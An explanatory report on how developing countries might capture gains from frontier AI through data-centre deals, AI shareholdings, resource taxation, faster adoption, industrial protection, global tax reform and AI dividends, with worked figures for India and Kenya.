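Few developing countries could build a frontier model, so most proposals are for them to gain access to AI, own part of it, sell inputs for it or adopt it sooner. Other proposals are for the countries that profit from AI to share the profits with them.

| Proposal | What it acts on | Effect on GDP | Effect on GNI | Best suited to |
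|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host foreign data centres | Access to frontier AI | Rises | Rises much less | Large middle-income countries with spare power |
| Buy foreign AI shares | AI rents | None | Rises | Middle-income countries with savings |
| Sell scarce inputs | Terms of trade | Rises | Rises, less if foreigners own the mines | Any country that has them |
| Improve power, credit and training | Adoption lag | Rises | Rises | Both, especially low-income countries |
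| Protect industry for a time | Export route | May rise later | May rise later | Large middle-income countries |
| Share AI income internationally | AI rents | Little | Depends on the form | Low-income countries |

### Data centres in return for access

American AI developers are short of electricity and sites for data centers. Leicht suggests that other countries offer both, and in return demand access to the frontier AI that runs there. The US government would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. This could protect a country against access restrictions like those of 2026, but only if it negotiates access before the company builds the data center.

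Google will invest about $15 billion in a data centre in Visakhapatnam, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, and the state is providing incentives worth Rs 22,000 crore, or about $2.5 billion, according to Sudhir's *Andhra Pradesh bags $15 bn Google project with Rs 22k-cr goodies*. A Google subsidiary will build the centre entirely with its own equity, according to NewsMeter's *Google $15B AI hub to new GCCs*. The centre will therefore raise India's GDP by much more than its GNI.

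A state press release, quoted by TelecomTalk, values the investment at nearly $10 billion. It projects that the centre will add about $1.2 billion a year to the state's output between 2028 and 2032 and support 188,220 direct and indirect jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster* notes that these projections rest partly on Google's own analysis. JKBFSL's *Google's Rs 10,000 crore Hyperscale Data Centre in Vizag* (2025) estimates only 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, including 5,000 to 6,000 direct ones.

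The state's two projections are hard to reconcile. If a $10 billion centre loses 10% of its value a year, it has to produce $1 billion a year to cover that loss. That would leave $200 million of the projected output, or about $1,100 for each of the 188,220 projected jobs. Either the job figure is too high or the output figure leaves out much of what the centre will earn.

The incentives are worth about two years of the projected output. Tax breaks cost the state little if Google would otherwise have built elsewhere, but any discounted land, water or electricity could have gone to other users. The rent and electricity payments the host receives also won't grow with the value of the AI.

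Low-income countries face a more basic obstacle, which is a shortage of electricity. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in Kenya, costing over $1 billion. The project ran into problems with power supply, policy and public interest, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reported that a flagship Kenyan project had been suspended and linked this to a lack of grid capacity. Kenya's peak demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts, and a one-gigawatt centre like the one in Visakhapatnam would need about two-fifths of that amount.

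India can supply a centre of that size without depriving many other users. In a poorer country, the same electricity would probably add more to growth if factories and workshops used it. A speaker interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, advises African governments to invest first in reliable power, shared access to computing, and training, and not to build large computing clusters of their own.

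### What would 1% of AI rents be worth?

The South could buy stock in AI companies, since it would need a large part of AI rents to keep its share of world income. Suppose AI rents came to 1% of world GDP, about $1.2 trillion a year, and Kenyans owned stock that earned 1% of them. Kenya's 57 million people would receive about $208 each, roughly a tenth of their average income. If rents rose to 5% of world GDP, the same stake would bring in over $1,000 each. India has about 25 times as many people, so a 1% stake would give each Indian only about $8 in the first case and $40 in the second.

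The stake would be hard to afford. At a price of 20 times annual profits, buying a claim to 1% of $1.2 trillion in annual rents would cost about $237 billion, well above Kenya's annual GDP. A more realistic fund of $2.4 billion would earn about $2 per Kenyan a year. Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so the fund would do better than an ordinary investment only if AI turned out more profitable than expected.

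AI shares could still be useful as insurance. If automation ruined a country's garment exports, AI companies would probably be doing well, so the shares would be worth more when the country most needed money. If AI advanced less than expected, the shares would lose value but the exports would be safer. This suits middle-income countries whose pension funds or central banks already invest abroad. A low-income government that borrowed to buy shares would be taking a much larger risk, and could earn a more reliable return by investing in its electricity supply.

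Trammell and Patel report that private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Shares in private firms are harder to buy, so public listings such as Anthropic's would help developing countries invest.

A government can also ask for shares instead of buying them. Korinek and Stiglitz propose that firms receiving state aid contribute shares to a fund owned by all citizens. If Andhra Pradesh had invested its Rs 22,000 crore alongside the subsidiary's Rs 87,520 crore, it would own about a fifth of the data centre. But Google could still keep most of the AI income elsewhere by paying its subsidiary little for the computing. A stake in the parent company would avoid this problem, though few states have enough bargaining power to get one.

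Owning part of the supply chain would raise GDP as well as GNI. Leicht's main examples are Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips, all of which took decades of investment. Malaysia could build on its existing work packaging and testing chips, but Malawi has no comparable starting point.

### Selling what AI can't easily replace

Leicht advises countries to look for bottlenecks, which are things that become more valuable as AI gets cheaper. However much AI speeds up research, someone still has to manufacture the medicines and machines it designs. Leicht mentions India's biotech production, and the same reasoning could apply to factories in Mexico or Viet Nam. This strategy suits countries that already have industrial skills, and it will stop working once robots have those skills too.

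Poorer countries can also earn income from minerals and energy. Africa Confidential argues that control of power, minerals and governance matters more for AI in Africa than computing power. Natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, which limits the gain, but even a small part of that is a lot of money for a small country.

One advantage of taxing natural resources is that companies can't move them to another country, whereas they can build their next robot factory elsewhere. Suppose a mine earns $1 billion a year beyond its costs and a normal profit, and foreigners own half of it. An extra 40% tax on those earnings raises $400 million. Half of that comes from the foreign owners, so GNI rises by $200 million, while GDP stays the same. The tax can't exceed what the resource earns, and a government that changes the terms too often will discourage companies from looking for new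 deposits.

Tourism could benefit as foreigners get richer, and Korinek and Stiglitz add medical tourism and retirement homes for people from rich countries, both of which need good local health care. Tourism has resisted automation better than factory work, but its income can stop suddenly, as it did in the pandemic. Nepal or Kenya can earn a good part of its foreign currency this way, but India is too large to do so. Leicht accepts that no such position lasts forever, and values it for the money it provides to find the next one.

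### Using AI sooner

More reliable power, cheaper credit and more technicians would shorten the adoption lag. These improvements raise both GDP and GNI as long as residents own most of the firms that benefit. In Latham-Proença's model, shortening the lag by one year eventually raises a country's income by about 17% if frontier growth reaches 18%, and by about 3% if it reaches only 5%. Unlike a fund full of AI shares, better power and credit would be worth having even if AI had no effect on growth.

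Korinek and Stiglitz favour public spending that also creates jobs for less-skilled workers. Building roads and power lines employs many people now and lowers firms' costs later. Wireless networks can spare a country the expense of laying cables everywhere. Korinek and Stiglitz also want governments to encourage technologies that use labour, such as AI advice that helps farmers raise yields, over those that replace it. The Ethiopian wheat programme is an example of this approach.

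They are more cautious about education. Schooling will not solve inequality if AI can do skilled work, but people need a basic level of it to use digital services. This is a reason for low-income countries to put literacy and practical training before AI degrees.

Leicht also recommends Danish "flexicurity", in which firms can dismiss workers easily and the state pays for generous temporary unemployment benefits and retraining. It could help Brazil or Thailand, which have large formal workforces and can collect payroll taxes. It would help fewer people in countries where most work on small farms or in family businesses and have no formal job to lose. Korinek and Stiglitz note that digital platforms could make it easier to collect the taxes such programmes need, because they record the earnings of workers such as taxi drivers.

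### Should countries protect their own industries?

A government could instead keep out AI-made goods, or foreign AI itself, until its own firms can compete. Leicht thinks this is how a country ends up on the permanent periphery. Firms that have to use inferior domestic AI become less competitive, so the government has to protect them too, and then their suppliers. The longer the protection lasts, the more painful it is to reopen the economy. Leicht cites Latin America in the 1970s, where attempts to develop in isolation soon failed.

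East Asia is the main counterexample. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that advisers told South Korea its comparative advantage was growing rice. The government rejected the advice because nobody had ever become rich by growing rice, and it used industrial policy to build manufacturing instead. Leicht accepts that early protection worked in South Korea and Taiwan, but points out that these countries designed it to prepare firms for world markets and were growing faster than the countries they competed with.

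Whether a protected industry can catch up depends heavily on how fast costs fall in the rest of the world. Suppose the industry's costs start 50% above the world level and fall by 6% a year. If costs elsewhere fall by 3% a year, the industry catches up in about 13 years and no longer needs protection. If AI makes costs elsewhere fall by 10% a year while the industry's still fall by 6%, its costs after 13 years are more than two and a half times the world level.

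Leicht doubts that ageing middle powers can repeat East Asia's success. The argument is weaker for India or Viet Nam, which are younger and still have a lot to copy. They could also protect their factories from imports while letting them use the best foreign AI, which would avoid the first step in Leicht's spiral. Protection would raise prices for buyers, so real incomes would fall before they rose. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that special interests can capture such policies, especially when a government won't admit to having them. A small low-income country's home market is too small to support an efficient factory, so it would do better to seek easier access to its neighbours' markets.

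### Changing the international rules

Companies can often avoid tax by reporting their profits in low-tax countries. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing each multinational's worldwide profits among countries by a formula, which would let a country tax an AI company that has customers there but no office. They warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage developing countries.

That disadvantage could be large. If AI companies made $1 trillion in profit and their sales were spread across countries in the same way as AI's estimated time savings, high-income countries could tax 96% of the profit and developing countries could tax the remaining $40 billion. At a rate of 15%, developing countries would collect $6 billion, or less than $1 per person. If the formula used population instead of sales, they would collect about $125 billion, or $18 per person, but the United States would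 have little reason to agree to it.

Korinek and Stiglitz also propose a joint competition authority for developing countries, since the largest technology companies are worth more than many countries produce in a year. Malawi couldn't restrain such a company alone, though India might. Korinek and Stiglitz would also let developing countries use patented inventions for free before the patents expire elsewhere, because inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. This would raise GDP by making technology cheaper, but it would help less with AI models, which developers protect mainly through secrecy.

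Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive global tax on capital, because under full automation little else could keep wealth from concentrating. They doubt that governments can agree on one. If investors earned 5% a year and reinvested it all in whichever of two equal countries taxed less, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, this would take less than a year. A tax haven could then grow so large that other countries would be afraid to punish it. The tax would also slow growth by discouraging saving. And it would help poor countries only if governments sent some of the revenue abroad, which Trammell and Patel call "even more utopian".

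### A worldwide AI dividend

*AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, includes such a transfer. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the US government charges companies for permits to use computing power and robots, then pays out most of the money. Each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032, while about four billion adults elsewhere, excluding China, receive an average of $1,200 a year, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. By 2035, the payments reach $1 million for American adults and $10,000 for those elsewhere.

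The foreign payments in 2032 would total $4.8 trillion, about 4% of today's world GDP. Each adult's $1,200 would be more than a quarter of today's average income per person in developing countries outside China. But Americans would receive 37 times as much at first and 100 times as much three years later, so the dividend could end extreme poverty while the gap with Americans kept widening. Recipients would also depend on a decision that American voters could reverse.

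Gifts from a foreign government count toward neither GDP nor GNI, so a test of the periphery hypothesis that used only those measures would miss most of this gain, even if the transfer were very large. The gifts do count toward gross national disposable income.

### What have governments and companies promised?

No government has committed to anything on this scale. Okolo, Reis and colleagues find in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance has no systematic way of spreading the benefits fairly around the world. The proposals closest to being taken up by politicians are national. For example, OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

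Frontier countries might share more of AI's benefits if they got something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists cooperation on AI governance as one possible motive. If the United States wanted other countries to help enforce rules on dangerous AI, those countries could ask for access to AI or money in exchange. India has much more to offer than Malawi, but poorer countries could strengthen their position by negotiating together.

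Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview whether poor countries would have to rely on philanthropy once labour was no longer scarce. Amodei replied that philanthropy should play a part but that growth is better when it comes from within a country. He proposed building data centres in Africa, provided China doesn't own them, and helping AI-driven biotech companies start up in developing countries, where local people would supervise the models.

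Data centres in Africa would face the problems with power and ownership seen in Kenya and India. The biotech idea is more promising for GNI, because local founders could own the companies, but it suits India or South Africa better than countries with few laboratories. Amodei also said the argument about human supervisors applies only during the transition, before AI can run such companies alone. He committed no money to either proposal.

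Anthropic's actual commitments are smaller or less specific. In September it signed a declaration with Kenya on cooperation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes health projects in Africa, including one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where Claude has cut the time the World Health Organization needs for an Ebola situation report from up to a day to under an hour. In June the company announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Fortune, 2026), but that is not a transfer to poor countries.

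The largest promise comes from Anthropic's co-founders personally, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. But *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding* (Vota, 2026) points out that nothing in the company's filings obliges anyone to spend money in a low-income country. If the pledge produced $100 billion and all of it went to developing countries outside China, they would receive about $19 per person, once. The same money could do a great deal of good if it were spent on vaccines or power lines in the poorest countries, but it would barely change their share of world income.
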